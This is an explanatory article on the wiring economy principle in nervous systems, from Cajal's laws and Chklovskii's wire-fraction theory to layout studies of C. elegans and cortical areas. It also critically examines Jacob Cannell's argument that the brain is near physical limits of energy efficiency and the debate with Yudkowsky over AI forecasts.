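# The wiring economy principle and the argument that the brain is near physical limits of efficiency

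## What is the wiring economy principle?

The wiring economy principle is the hypothesis that evolution has arranged nervous systems so that they need little wire, meaning the long, thin branches through which nerve cells send and receive signals. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed it in the 1890s, based on what he saw under the microscope. A century later, Dmitri Chklovskii and others expressed it in equations that gave numerical predictions anatomists could check. In 2022, Jacob Cannell used the energy consumption of wire to argue that the brain computes about as efficiently as physics allows a conventional machine to, which would limit how far and how fast AI could surpass it. His claim is different from the wiring economy principle, because a brain could use very little wire for its circuit and still use far more energy per millimetre than it needs to.

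### Nerve cells and the cost of wire

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a cell body, branching dendrites that collect signals, and usually one axon, a thinner fibre that also branches and carries the cell's output. An axon passes signals to another cell at a contact called a synapse, most often on a dendrite. In the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of a mammal's brain, the grey matter is a sheet a few millimetres thick that contains cell bodies, dendrites, synapses and local axons. The white matter beneath it consists of long axons that connect distant areas, and takes up 44% of cortical volume in humans, according to *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003).

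A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds about 100,000 neurons and 4 kilometres of axon, with an average diameter of 0.3 micrometres. *Tracing nerve fibers with volume electron microscopy to quantitatively analyze brain connectivity* (2024) reports up to 9 kilometres of axons and dendrites together per cubic millimetre of neuropil, the tangle of fibres and synapses between the cell bodies. The two figures are not quite comparable because the second is for neuropil only, but they are similar in scale.

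Wire burdens an animal in several ways. It fills space, and a larger brain needs a heavier skull and more muscle to carry it. Cells have to build and maintain the wire, and signals take longer to travel along a longer path. Wire also uses energy. Karbowski (2014) points out in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* that a longer fibre has more surface, so more sodium ions leak in and the cell must pump more of them out. Laughlin and Sejnowski estimate that sending impulses along axons uses more than a third of the energy that cortical grey matter receives. Nobody has worked out how these burdens add up for a given wire, and *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* (2025) describes the exact biological cost as unresolved. Researchers generally use length or volume as a stand-in.

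### Cajal's three laws

Cajal arrived at the principle while trying to explain the shapes of neurons. Some axons grow from a dendrite instead of the cell body, and some cell bodies sit well to one side of the path that signals take. As long as he believed that every signal had to pass through the cell body, these arrangements looked like bad design. Once he accepted that signals could pass straight from dendrite to axon, he could explain them as economical. In *Textura del sistema nervioso del hombre y de los vertebrados*, whose first volume appeared in 1899, he set out three laws of economy, for time, material and space.

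Ramón y Cajal's leading example of saving time is the spinal ganglion, a cluster of sensory neurons beside the spinal cord. In a ray, the cell bodies lie in the path of the signal, and the fibres wind between them. In a cat, the cell bodies have moved to the edge of the cluster, each attached to its main fibre by a side stalk, and the fibres run nearly straight through the middle. White matter illustrates the same law on a larger scale. He estimated that fibres as long as those of the spinal cord would have to run three or four times as far if they wound among cell bodies.

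As an example of saving material, he pointed to the "crook cells" in the optic lobe of reptiles. Their axon starts high up on a dendrite, close to its destination. It would have to be almost twice as long if it started from the cell body, which is lower down. He also used the law to predict where the axon starts in the granule cells of the cerebellum, whose axons climb towards the surface. It should start from an upward-pointing dendrite if the cell has one, and otherwise from the top of the cell body. He went back to his old slides and found this pattern.

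Axons that start on dendrites may do more than save material, however. Triarhou (2014), in *Axons emanating from dendrites*, connects Cajal's observation with recordings from rodents, in which about half the main neurons in one region of the hippocampus have such an axon. Inputs to the dendrite where the axon starts trigger the cell more easily than inputs elsewhere. The arrangement therefore affects both what the neuron computes and how much material it uses, and it is impossible to determine from anatomy alone which effect evolution selected for.

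The law of space concerns how cells are packed. In the retina, the bulky cell bodies lie in their own layers, which leaves the layers between them free for synapses. If a species has more cells of one type than their usual layer can hold, the extra cell bodies sit in a neighbouring layer, but their branches keep their normal connections.

Cajal knew that these laws can conflict. The stalk in the cat's ganglion is extra wire, which he described as "sacrificing economy of matter in favor of economy of time" (translated in Budd and Kisvárday, 2012, *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*). He did not say how much extra wire a given saving in time would justify. Later measurements suggest an answer for cortical axons. In *Neocortical Axon Arbors Trade-off Material and Conduction Delay Conservation*, Budd and colleagues (2010) found that these axons use roughly 10–20% more wire than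 the minimum and deliver their signals much sooner as a result.

### Why three fifths of the tissue should be wire

In *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits*, Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002) asked what fraction of the neuropil axons and dendrites should occupy.

The argument starts from a conflict between speed and size. In an axon without an insulating sheath, signal speed grows as the square root of the diameter, so a fibre four times as thick conducts twice as fast. Thickening a single axon therefore helps, but if all the axons thicken, they push the tissue apart and every signal has further to go.

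Let *d* be the diameter of the axons relative to their real diameter, *v* the volume of the tissue relative to its real volume, and *f* the wire fraction of the real tissue. Then

v = d²·f·v^(1/3) + (1 − f)

The first term is the volume of the wire. Its cross-section grows as d², and its length grows as v^(1/3), because distances in a block of tissue go up as the cube root of the volume. The second term is everything else (synapses, supporting cells, fluid), which keeps its volume throughout. The delay between two points is distance divided by speed, so it is proportional to

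v^(1/3) / d^(1/2)

The delay is shortest at an intermediate axon thickness. Signals travel very slowly along extremely thin axons, but very thick axons enlarge the tissue, so signals have farther to travel.

To find where the delay is shortest, suppose that every axon becomes 1% thicker. Signals then travel 0.5% faster. At the minimum, longer distances exactly cancel this gain, so distances must also grow by 0.5%, which means that the tissue swells by 1.5%. The wire gains 2% in cross-section and 0.5% in length, or 2.5% in volume, while nothing else grows. This swells the whole tissue by 1.5% only if wire's share of the volume, f, is 1.5/2.5, or 3/5. The minimum therefore falls at the real diameter, d = 1, only if f = 3/5. Thicker axons would shorten the delays if f were smaller, and thinner axons would shorten them if f were larger.

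A signal fades as it spreads along a dendrite, and the distance it covers also grows as the square root of the dendrite's diameter. The calculation can therefore treat axons and dendrites together as wire.

Delays change little near their minimum. If real tissue has a wire fraction of 60% and all its axons become almost 30% thinner, the fraction drops to 40%, but by these equations delays lengthen by only about 3.4%. Either natural selection acted on quite small losses of speed, or something besides speed keeps the wire fraction where it is.

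Chklovskii and colleagues offer two candidates, each from a further thought experiment in which delays stay constant. One concerns the number of synapses. Adding synapses enlarges the tissue, so axons must be longer, and also thicker to keep signals on time. The volume of wire then grows as v^(5/3), where v is the volume of the tissue. The volume left for everything else rises at first, peaks when wire takes up 3/5 of the tissue, and then shrinks. A cortex at 3/5 thus holds as many synapses as it can without slower signals or some other sacrifice.

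The other concerns layout. If the components were rearranged so that the same connections needed wire 25% longer on average, the wire would also have to be thicker to keep signals on time. Its volume would grow as the fifth power of its length, or about threefold, even before the tissue swelled to make room. When wire already fills 3/5 of the tissue, no amount of swelling can restore the original delays. *Wiring Optimization in the Brain* (Chklovskii and Stevens, 1999), which presents an earlier version of the theory, also concludes that any rearrangement that needs more wire reduces computing power. This argument limits how wasteful the layout can be, but it does not show that no shorter layout exists.

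To test the prediction, Chklovskii and colleagues cut mouse brain into slices about 60 nanometres thick, photographed them under an electron microscope, and sorted 4,837 outlines from 12 samples by type. The wire fraction was 0.59 in the visual cortex, 0.62 in the olfactory cortex and 0.54 in the hippocampus, and the mean was 0.585. Axons took up a larger share and dendrites a smaller one in the visual cortex than in the other two regions, but the total wire fractions were similar.

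The agreement is impressive for a theory with no adjustable constant, but the samples were tiny. All twelve together would fit in a cube about 6 micrometres on a side, and four samples per region are too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes a much larger reconstruction, with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, which would allow a far stricter test.

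The measured wire fraction also depends on what counts as wire. The samples left out cell bodies and blood vessels, which make up about 16% and 1% of the neocortex. Counting them as non-wire lowers the wire fraction of grey matter to 50%. If cell bodies grow and shrink along with their branches, they belong with the wire, and the figure rises to 66%. Chklovskii and colleagues think the true value is between the two. The prediction also depends heavily on the square-root law. In axons with an insulating sheath, speed rises in direct proportion to diameter, and the same reasoning then gives an optimal wire fraction close to 1, so the figure of 3/5 does not apply to white matter.

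They add the more basic caution that evolution may have been optimising something else, with the match to 3/5 as a by-product. Even if the match is not a by-product, "optimal" here means only the best value of one quantity with everything else held fixed, including the circuit diagram, the size of the synapses and the electrical properties of the membrane. This leaves open whether a different circuit could do the same job with fewer connections, or a different kind of fibre could carry the same signals more efficiently.

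### Finding the shortest layout

The best-known form of the principle concerns the position of neurons rather than their thickness. Researchers take the connections between neurons as given and look for the spatial arrangement that needs the least wire. They have done this for whole nervous systems, and have studied a related question about the branching shapes of single neurons.

Most neurons in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, respond more strongly to one eye than to the other. In some mammals, left-eye and right-eye neurons are mixed together. In others, they form ocular dominance patterns, which are either alternating stripes or patches of one kind surrounded by the other. Chklovskii and Koulakov (1999), in *Ocular dominance patterns in mammalian visual cortex*, proposed that each pattern is the layout that needs the least wiring for a particular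 set of connections.

Their simplest example puts neurons on a square grid, one unit apart. Each neuron must connect with three neurons of its own eye and one of the other. In a striped layout, all four partners can be immediate neighbours, so each neuron needs 4 units of wire. In a mixed layout, each neuron has too few same-eye neighbours, so one connection has to run along a diagonal and the total rises to about 4.41. If each neuron instead needs two partners from each eye, the mixed layout uses 4 units per neuron and the striped layout uses about 4.41.

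Calculations with many more connections per neuron gave the same general picture. They predicted that, regardless of the exact ratio of connections, stripes need the least wiring when the two eyes have similar numbers of neurons, and patches need the least when one eye's share drops below about 40%. Macaque monkeys provide a natural test, because the balance between the eyes shifts across their visual cortex. The eyes have equal shares in the part that serves the centre of the visual field, and the pattern there is striped. Further out, one eye dominates and the stripes break up into patches, at about the place where Chklovskii and Koulakov marked the smaller share as 40%. In a Cebus monkey, the change came where the smaller share was between 32% and 43%.

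This is decent support, although the authors judged the match by eye and the savings are small. In part of the range they studied, stripes and patches differ by only about 2% in total wire. Species with mixed neurons are harder to explain, since mixing uses the least wire only if the numbers of same-eye and other-eye connections agree to within about 1%. Chklovskii and Koulakov could find no measurements of that ratio and could only guess that same-eye connections are more numerous in animals with stripes. The theory also takes the connections as given, so it doesn't explain why a visual cortex should have one ratio and not another, and it shows that stripes are optimal only for a cortex that needs those connections.

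## Do real nervous systems use as little wire as they could?

The calculations about ocular dominance compare a few possible patterns within one brain area. In a stricter test, researchers take a complete set of connections and search for any layout that would need less wire. The result depends on what they hold fixed. For example, they can keep the connections and move the neurons, or keep the tips of a cell's branches and redraw the paths between them. A nervous system can be close to the minimum in one such test and far above it in another.

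### Moving the neurons of a worm

The usual test animal is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. It has only 302 neurons, connected in much the same way in every individual, and anatomists have traced the connections under the electron microscope.

Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006), in *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, studied the 279 neurons outside the worm's throat. They posed this as a component placement problem, keeping the connections and varying the positions. They also fixed the sense organs and muscles at their real positions, and let every neuron move along the length of the body. Their cost function has the form

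C = Σ Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + Σ Bᵢₖ(xᵢ − sₖ)²

The first sum runs over pairs of neurons, where xᵢ and xⱼ are their positions and Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them. The second sum does the same for connections between neurons and the organs or muscles at the fixed positions sₖ. With squared distances, the connections act like springs, and the total of the two sums is smallest when each neuron sits at the weighted average of the positions of everything it connects to. Without the second sum, the total would be smallest with all the neurons in one spot, so the connections to organs and muscles keep the layout spread out. These connections account for only about 8% of the total, according to *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network* (Gushchin and Tang, 2015).

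Most neurons in the calculated layout lay close to their real positions. But the match was far from complete, and the layout did not reproduce the grouping of neurons into ganglia, the clusters that hold most of the worm's neurons. Chen and colleagues also tried other functions of distance, and squared distance gave the closest match. No one knows how the burden of a wire really depends on its length, so part of the agreement may come from the choice of function.

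They offered two explanations for why some neurons lay far from their predicted positions. Some neurons help to guide other axons during development, so their fibres may have a use that the adult wiring diagram does not show. Others are command neurons, which control the worm's movement, and their function may require a position that uses extra wire. Both ideas are plausible, but they were proposed after the misfits were known, and a cost function modified to allow for them is bound to fit better.

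Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, reached a much less favourable result for the same animal. They added up the plain lengths of all connections among 277 neurons in two dimensions. Their program swapped neurons between existing positions, keeping the connections unchanged, and found a layout with 48% less wire. Rearranging only the neurons in the ganglia at the front of the worm cut the wire among them by 49%.

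Part of this gap comes from the different measures. Chen and colleagues asked how far each neuron was from its predicted place, while Kaiser and Hilgetag asked how much total length a better layout would save. The result also depends on which neurons are held in place. Gushchin and Tang fixed the sensory and motor neurons, since these have to serve particular organs and muscles, and moved only the 86 interneurons, which connect other neurons to one another. The best layout had 430 millimetres of wire, compared with 663 in the real one, a saving of 35%. Random positions for the interneurons gave 955 millimetres on average. The real worm thus achieves a little over half of the possible saving relative to a random layout, which is good evidence that wire length matters but is not the only thing that does.

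These totals assume a separate straight wire for every connection, but most of the worm's neurons have an unbranched fibre that forms synapses with several partners as it passes them. If three partners lie 1, 2 and 3 units away in the same direction, separate wires need 6 units in total, while a shared fibre needs 3. *Mesoscopic organization reveals the constraints governing C. elegans nervous system* (2009) warns that counting separate wires may grossly overestimate what the worm uses. The 48% saving therefore applies to the summed distances between connected neurons, and the saving in actual tissue could be quite different.

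Kaiser and Hilgetag attribute the excess to long connections, which let a signal reach its destination in fewer steps. When they replaced the real connections with the shortest possible ones, the typical path between two neurons passed through more intermediate cells. Each intermediate cell adds delay and a chance of error, so an animal could benefit from using extra wire for shortcuts.

Short paths cannot be the full explanation, though. *Mesoscopic organization reveals the constraints governing C. elegans nervous system* also reports a test that kept the neurons in their real positions and shuffled the connections. Shuffled networks with more wire had shorter paths, which confirms the trade-off. But shuffled networks with the same amount of wire as the worm had much shorter paths than the worm does. If evolution had balanced only wire against the number of steps, the worm's paths should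 be shorter.

Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja (2007), in *Optimally wired subnetwork determines neuroanatomy of Caenorhabditis elegans*, replied that a non-optimal network can contain an optimal one. They looked at the wires that join sensory and motor neurons to sense organs and muscles, which make up only 15% of all connections. This subnetwork is close to optimal, and by itself it predicts the main features of how neurons group into ganglia and explains why so many are in the head. They also developed a method for separating a network into optimal and non-optimal parts, and used it to find a near-optimal part containing 84% of the neurons, with a position error of 5.4%.

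The 15% result is the more convincing of the two, because its set of connections is defined in advance on biological grounds. Searching for the neurons that fit guarantees some improvement, because the search leaves out the worst misfits. Even so, the reply suggests that a large possible saving might not mean the worm wastes wire. If its neurons must stay near the organs they serve, it may have little freedom to shorten its other connections.

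*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compares a model of fruit fly vision, built from the measured connections and the geometry of the eye, with randomised versions of the circuit. Randomised circuits with the same total wire and the same mix of short and long connections were always slightly less accurate than the real one. Some others were more accurate, but they had many more long connections and used much more wire. The fly's circuit therefore seems to use its wire well, though its small advantage over random circuits with the same amount of wire means that the exact pattern of connections adds only modestly to accuracy in this model.

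### Moving the areas of the cortex

Studies of the cortex disagree in a similar way. *Connectivity optimization and the positioning of cortical areas* (2003) compares the real arrangement of a group of cortical areas with many alternatives, and reports that the real one needs the smallest volume of axons. Kaiser and Hilgetag found that rearranging 95 areas of the macaque cortex could shorten the total wiring by 32%.

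The two results can both hold because the studies counted different things. If the cost is volume, a thick bundle of axons counts for more than a thin one of the same length. Kaiser and Hilgetag counted each connection between two areas once, however many axons it had. If the thickest bundles mostly join neighbours, a layout can be very efficient by volume and still look wasteful when thickness is ignored. The 2003 result also concerns a small group of areas in the frontal part of the macaque cortex, and such a group contains few of the long connections that make savings possible across the whole cortex.

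Volume is probably the better measure of the resources the tissue requires, but a small group of areas is weak evidence about the layout of the whole cortex. Each neighbourhood of the cortex could well have the best internal order even if the neighbourhoods are further apart than they need to be.

For the human brain, *The Wiring Economy Principle* (2011) describes a calculation that started with the known connections and placed the areas at random within the brain's outline. Each time, rearranging the areas to minimise wiring cost produced a layout very similar to the real brain's. This is consistent with the 32% figure, since a layout can resemble the best one and still need noticeably more wire. The reverse calculation, which kept the areas in their real positions and minimised wire, did not reproduce the real connections.

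Researchers led from Monash University have since tried another way to predict the connections from the brain's shape. According to Xinhua's *Brain shape found to guide neural wiring* (2026), in their model, connections form preferentially between places that share resonant patterns of activity, which depend on the brain's shape much as a drum's vibrations depend on its shape. The model predicted which areas connect and where the connections run, in species from mice to humans. If the model is right, some of the order that anatomists have attributed to saving wire could come from the physics of activity in a brain of a given shape. The model does not show whether a layout with less wire exists.

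### Redrawing the branches of a single cell

Anton-Sanchez, Bielza and colleagues (2016), in *Wiring Economy of Pyramidal Cells in the Juvenile Rat Somatosensory Cortex*, came closest to finding a true minimum. They studied 288 pyramidal cells, the most common type of neuron in the cortex, from two-week-old rats. They marked every root, branch point and tip of each cell's basal dendrites, which spread out around the base of the cell body. They then used a search program to look for a shorter way to join the same points with straight lines, keeping the number of branches at each branch point the same.

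The savings were small, averaging from 1.01% in layer IV of the cortex to 2.06% in layer Va. In one cell, the length fell from 1,955 to 1,913 micrometres, and the largest saving for any cell was just under 5%. The program does not guarantee the shortest solution, but it ran 20 times for each cell, so a much shorter one is unlikely. *Dendritic and Axonal Wiring Optimization of Cortical GABAergic Interneurons* (2016), by the same group, applied the method to other cells and found that their dendrites were also near the minimum, with their axons somewhat further from it.

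Budd and Kisvárday argue that axons and dendrites balance material against delay. They illustrate the idea with 80 points that a branching fibre must connect to a common root. The layout with the least wire sends many signals along roundabout routes. The fastest layout is a star, with a separate fibre from the root to each point, but it needs far more wire. Between these extremes, a modest amount of extra wire removes much of the delay. As they gave more weight to delay, the routes became steadily shorter, while the amount of wire rose slowly until the weight reached about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and steeply after that.

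This fits the 10–20% of extra wire that Budd and colleagues had measured in cortical axons. But the weight on delay is adjustable, so many different trees will match the theory at some setting. Budd and Kisvárday found support for the trade-off in single neurons and in the long tracts between cortical areas. They concluded that they had too few data to judge whether it holds at the intermediate scale of local circuits.

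### Steiner trees and the case for surface area

In the rat study, the branch points had to stay where they were. A stricter standard fixes only the points that need connecting and lets the branch points go anywhere. The shortest network under these rules is a Steiner tree. For example, two crossing diagonals join the four corners of a square with sides one unit long, using 2.83 units of wire. The Steiner tree uses 2.73, because it replaces the crossing with two three-way junctions joined by a short bar.

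Meng, Piazza and colleagues (2026), in *Surface optimization governs the local design of physical networks*, tested three rules that every Steiner tree obeys:

- Every branch point joins exactly three links, since splitting a four-way junction into two three-way junctions saves length.
- The three links lie in one plane.
- They meet at equal angles of 120°.

The last two rules follow from a balance of forces. If the three links pulled on the junction with equal strength, it would come to rest only where the pulls cancelled, which happens only when they lie in a plane at 120° to one another.

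They checked these rules in three-dimensional scans of human neurons, fruit fly neurons, human blood vessels, tropical trees, corals and the small plant *Arabidopsis*. Most branch points joined three links, but four-way junctions made up 17% of branch points in human neurons, 6.5% in fly neurons and 18% in tropical trees. Where three links met, they usually did not lie in one plane. The angles varied widely and did not cluster around 120° in any of the six networks. Treating the links as simple cylinders and minimising their volume allows a wider range of angles, but still rules out four-way junctions and requires the links at each junction to lie in one plane.

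Meng and colleagues propose that these networks minimise surface area instead. In their model, each link is a tube with a minimum circumference, and the tubes must join smoothly. The shape with the least surface is very hard to calculate, but string theorists had already worked on an equivalent problem, in which the paths of colliding strings form branching surfaces. Their methods made the calculation manageable.

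When the links are thin, the layout matches a Steiner tree. As they thicken, the two three-way junctions between four points move closer together and merge into one four-way junction when the links' circumference reaches about 0.83 times the radius of the arrangement. Thickness also changes the angles at a junction. If two links are equally thick and the third has a circumference below about 0.6 of theirs, the thick links form a straight line and the thin one leaves at a right angle. Above that ratio, the thick links bend away from a straight line, and they bend more as the third link gets thicker.

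These right-angled sprouts appeared in all six networks. They made up 18.4% of junctions with two equally thick links in human neurons, 13.8% in fly neurons and 52.8% in corals. Of the 4,003 sprouts in the human neurons, 3,911 (98%) ended in a synapse. Meng and colleagues identify the sprouts with dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which many neurons receive signals, and argue that neurons use them to reach nearby cells with little material.

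The sprouts are weaker evidence for surface area than they may appear. The shortest link from an existing straight branch to a nearby point is perpendicular to the branch, so a spine added to a finished dendrite should stick out at a right angle even if only length matters. Work on arteries in 1976 had also predicted angles close to 90° for very thin side branches. Unlike that work, the new theory also predicts right angles for side branches of moderate thickness. The threshold varies from 0.52 in fly neurons and tropical trees to 0.92 in corals, so the theory has some room to fit the data. The four-way junctions are harder to explain with the older theories, and Meng and colleagues checked that limited image resolution had not created them.

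Surface area is a reasonable candidate for the quantity that neurons minimise. Physics Today's *The new math of network optimization, courtesy of string theory* (2026) notes that the outer surface of a nerve cell's branch often takes the most resources to build. A cell with a larger surface also uses more energy to pump out sodium. However, an earlier review, *Generative models for network neuroscience* (2017), cites evidence that the branches of single neurons minimise volume more strongly than length or surface area. Meng and colleagues accept that volume matters in neurons. In their simulations, shapes with excess surface also had excess volume, so data on branching may not easily show whether neurons minimise surface area or volume.

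Their theory concerns the shape of individual junctions and does not account for the size of the whole network. Total length averaged 25% above the Steiner minimum across the six kinds of network. They suggest that function has more influence at this larger scale.

This 25% is far above the 1–2% that Anton-Sanchez and colleagues found, but their method kept each cell's branch points in place, whereas a Steiner tree can move them. For example, a cell could connect three tips at the corners of a triangle with sides one unit long by running a straight branch along one side and a second branch from its midpoint to the opposite corner. This takes 1.87 units of wire, which is the least possible if the junction has to stay at that midpoint, so the method used on the rat cells would give a saving of zero. A Steiner tree moves the junction to the centre of the triangle and needs 1.73 units, so by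 that standard the same cell has almost 8% too much wire. The rat study also measured straight lines between points, which removes any excess due to bends, and the 25% is an average that includes trees, corals and blood vessels. The rat dendrites join their existing branch points with close to the least possible wire, but the branch points themselves may not be in the places that would save the most wire.

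## How does Cannell argue that the brain is near physical limits, and what does he infer about AI?

Cannell's argument is about the energy that wire uses to carry a signal, regardless of how well the brain arranges its wiring. He presented it in *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, to make a forecast about AI.

### From one bit to a millimetre of wire

The energy argument runs as follows.

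1. A machine that erases one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This is the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. At room temperature it is about 0.018 electronvolts (eV), or 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
2. A bit that has to withstand thermal noise needs more energy. If a barrier of energy E holds the bit in place, noise flips it with probability e^(−E/kT). At E = kT ln 2 this probability is one half, so on this account a device at the Landauer limit is useless. Cannell works with bit energies between 0.1 eV, where about 2% of bits flip, and 1 eV, where errors are extremely rare.
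3. A wire is a row of tiles about a nanometre long, and each tile is a minimal computer that copies a bit to its neighbour. Each copy costs one bit energy. Cannell adapted this tile model from engineers who study the limits of chips, and he takes the tile's size from the quantum wavelength of an electron, which is about 1 nanometre at 1 eV.
4. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which he rounds to 10⁻¹⁹, and a millimetre contains a million tiles. Sending one bit a millimetre therefore costs about 10⁻¹³ joules, or 100 femtojoules. At 0.1 eV, with extra circuitry to correct the errors, it costs about 10 femtojoules.
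5. Real chips fall in this range. One design that he cites uses 40.4 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

The predicted range spans a factor of ten, so its match with real chips is loose. Critics also dispute whether the tile model describes a true minimum.

Cannell also understates the error rate at 1 eV. He puts it at 10⁻²⁵ and calculates that a chip of ideal transistors would make about two errors a month. The formula in step 2 gives about 10⁻¹⁷, which would mean more than a hundred errors a second. Correcting this hardly changes the energy required, because errors fall exponentially as the barrier rises, and about 1.5 eV is enough to reach 10⁻²⁵.

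The argument covers only irreversible computers, which turn the energy of their signals into heat. Light and superconducting wires can carry signals over long distances with far less energy, but Cannell sets both aside as impractical inside a chip or a brain. He rules out light because its wavelength is about a thousand times larger than an electron's. He cites an optical link that uses 5,000 femtojoules per bit, which is less than a wire at 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre would use only over distances of more than 5 centimetres.

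### The energy of the brain's wire

To apply this cost to the brain, Cannell assumes 10⁹ metres of axons and dendrites, which is 10¹⁸ nanometres, carrying an average of 10 bits per second:

10¹⁸ nm × 10 bits/s × 10⁻¹⁹ J per bit per nm = 1 watt

With the lower bit energy, the result is 0.1 watts. Cannell puts the brain's energy budget at 10 watts, although 20 watts is a common figure. Laughlin and Sejnowski estimated that impulses use more than a third of the energy in cortical grey matter. If that share held throughout the brain, axons would use over 3 of Cannell's 10 watts, roughly three times his minimum of about 1 watt. This is the basis for saying that the brain's wiring is within an order of magnitude of the limit.

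Both inputs to the calculation are uncertain. Cannell gives the human brain a volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres. If half of that were grey matter wired as densely as mouse cortex, which has 4 to 9 kilometres of wire per cubic millimetre, it would contain 2 to 4.5 billion metres of wire, two to five times his figure. Human tissue may well differ from mouse tissue, but his estimate of wire length looks low if anything.

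His data rate of 10 bits per second seems too high. Elsewhere in the post he says the average neuron fires once every two seconds, so each impulse would have to carry 20 bits. At that firing rate, even a neuron that timed its impulses to the millisecond could convey only about 12 bits per impulse, and real neurons are noisier than that. The two errors have opposite effects on the estimate, so 1 watt may still be roughly what the tile model implies for a human brain.

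Cannell also cites an estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that an impulse uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules to travel a millimetre along an insulated axon, or 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nanometre. He presents this as support because it is only about twice the Landauer limit, but it is also half of his own lower figure for a wire and a twentieth of the figure in the sum above. If Merkle is right and an impulse carries at least one bit, insulated axons already use less energy per bit than Cannell's supposed minimum.

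In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, remarks that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. He expects this to be very far from the theoretical limits, though he does not offer a calculation. He does know of other biological processes that come close, such as protein assembly.

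### Synapses and graphics chips

Cannell supports the wire calculation with two other estimates. One concerns synapses, which he compares to the connections in an artificial neural network. He says a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength in analog form, using many charged particles. Each particle is unreliable, so precision depends on how many take part. At the roughly 70 millivolts the brain uses, a precision of β bits requires about 2^(2β) particles. Eight bits therefore requires about 65,000, which he rounds up to 100,000. At 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

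The brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about every two seconds. This gives 10¹⁴ multiplications per second, or up to 10¹⁵ if each synaptic event counts as several. The minimum power needed is then 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell notes that about 100,000 ions do cross the membrane when a typical synapse transmits a signal.

The result depends heavily on the choice of eight bits, since each extra bit of precision quadruples the energy. Cannell cites measurements from the hippocampus that put average precision near five bits, which would take about 1,000 particles and a sixty-fourth of the energy. He answers that the most precise synapses account for most of the total energy. That is right if a fair share of synapses reach eight bits, which he assumes rather than measures.

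The other estimate uses the graphics chips (GPUs) that ran most AI software in 2021. Such a chip switched transistors about 10¹⁹ times per second using about 100 watts, whereas ideal switches at 1 eV each would need about 1 watt. Allowing for the wiring between transistors, Cannell estimates that the chip used 10 to 100 times the minimum power. He also estimates that the chip and the brain perform similar numbers of operations per second. Since the brain uses about 30 times less power, he concludes that it must be within an order of magnitude or two of the limit.

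This comparison is the weakest of the three because it uses the minimum energy for the chip's own circuits. Digital multipliers may be an inefficient way to do what a synapse does. If so, a brain could use much less energy than the chip and still be far above the minimum for the task.

### What "near the limit" covers

Cannell concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the energy limit for an irreversible computer of its size. The size matters because he also thinks the brain could have about a tenth of its current radius, and a smaller brain would need less wire. He attributes the brain's size partly to cooling. By his calculation, giving off ten watts through a hundredth of the surface area would raise its temperature to about 1,180 kelvin. But his formula applies only to objects that lose all their heat by radiation, whereas blood carries heat out of the brain and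 engineers can pump coolant through a machine. The limit on the brain's size therefore need not apply to AI hardware.

He also takes the arrangement of the wire as given. He writes that the efficiency of the geometry "is a circuit/algorithm level question", and his notes cite neither Cajal nor Chklovskii. The wiring economy principle is thus a separate premise, and his conclusion depends little on it. Researchers have found layouts for the worm and the macaque that would save between a third and a half of the total wire length. A saving of that size would lower his 1-watt figure to between 0.5 and 0.7 watts, which is a small change in an argument about factors of ten.

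A different circuit that did the same job with a hundredth of the wire would matter far more, and neither the energy calculation nor the anatomical studies can rule one out. Cannell's evidence against such a circuit is indirect. People recognise objects in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred successive steps in the brain. Artificial networks trained on natural images also develop early features like those in the visual cortex. But a circuit with few steps can still contain many unnecessary parts, and two designs may share a solution that isn't the best one. Cannell thinks evolution has come so close to the optimum on the things we can measure that we should expect the same of the brain's algorithms. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but it is much less well supported than the physical argument.

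### Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude

Cannell was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky estimated that the brain is "something like half a million times less efficient" than the thermodynamic limit. He reasoned that neurons must pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of axon and dendrite before they can fire again.

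The disagreement is mostly about how much of the brain's work is necessary rather than how much energy it uses. At 10 watts and 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, the brain uses 10⁻¹³ joules per event, or about 35 million times the Landauer limit. If a synaptic event amounts to erasing a few dozen bits, the brain uses about six orders of magnitude more energy than it needs. Cannell puts the excess at about one order of magnitude because he counts much more of the work as necessary. He allows roughly 10⁻¹⁴ joules per event for moving bits along wire and at least 10⁻¹⁵ joules for the multiplication. If the energy spent on wire turned out to be avoidable, his synapse estimate alone would leave the brain one to two orders of magnitude above the minimum.

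The physicist Jared Kaplan's view is closer to Yudkowsky's. According to interview notes from Open Philanthropy, he accepted that 20 watts allows at most about 10²² bit erasures per second, but thought the brain's computation was almost certainly many orders of magnitude below that.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell also argues from the history of chips. Manufacturers are running out of ways to shrink circuits, yet the brain is still more energy-efficient. He reasons that if the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, chips should have overtaken it long before progress slowed. This is some evidence for his view, but progress can also slow because smaller features become too hard to manufacture, which would tell us little about thermodynamic limits.

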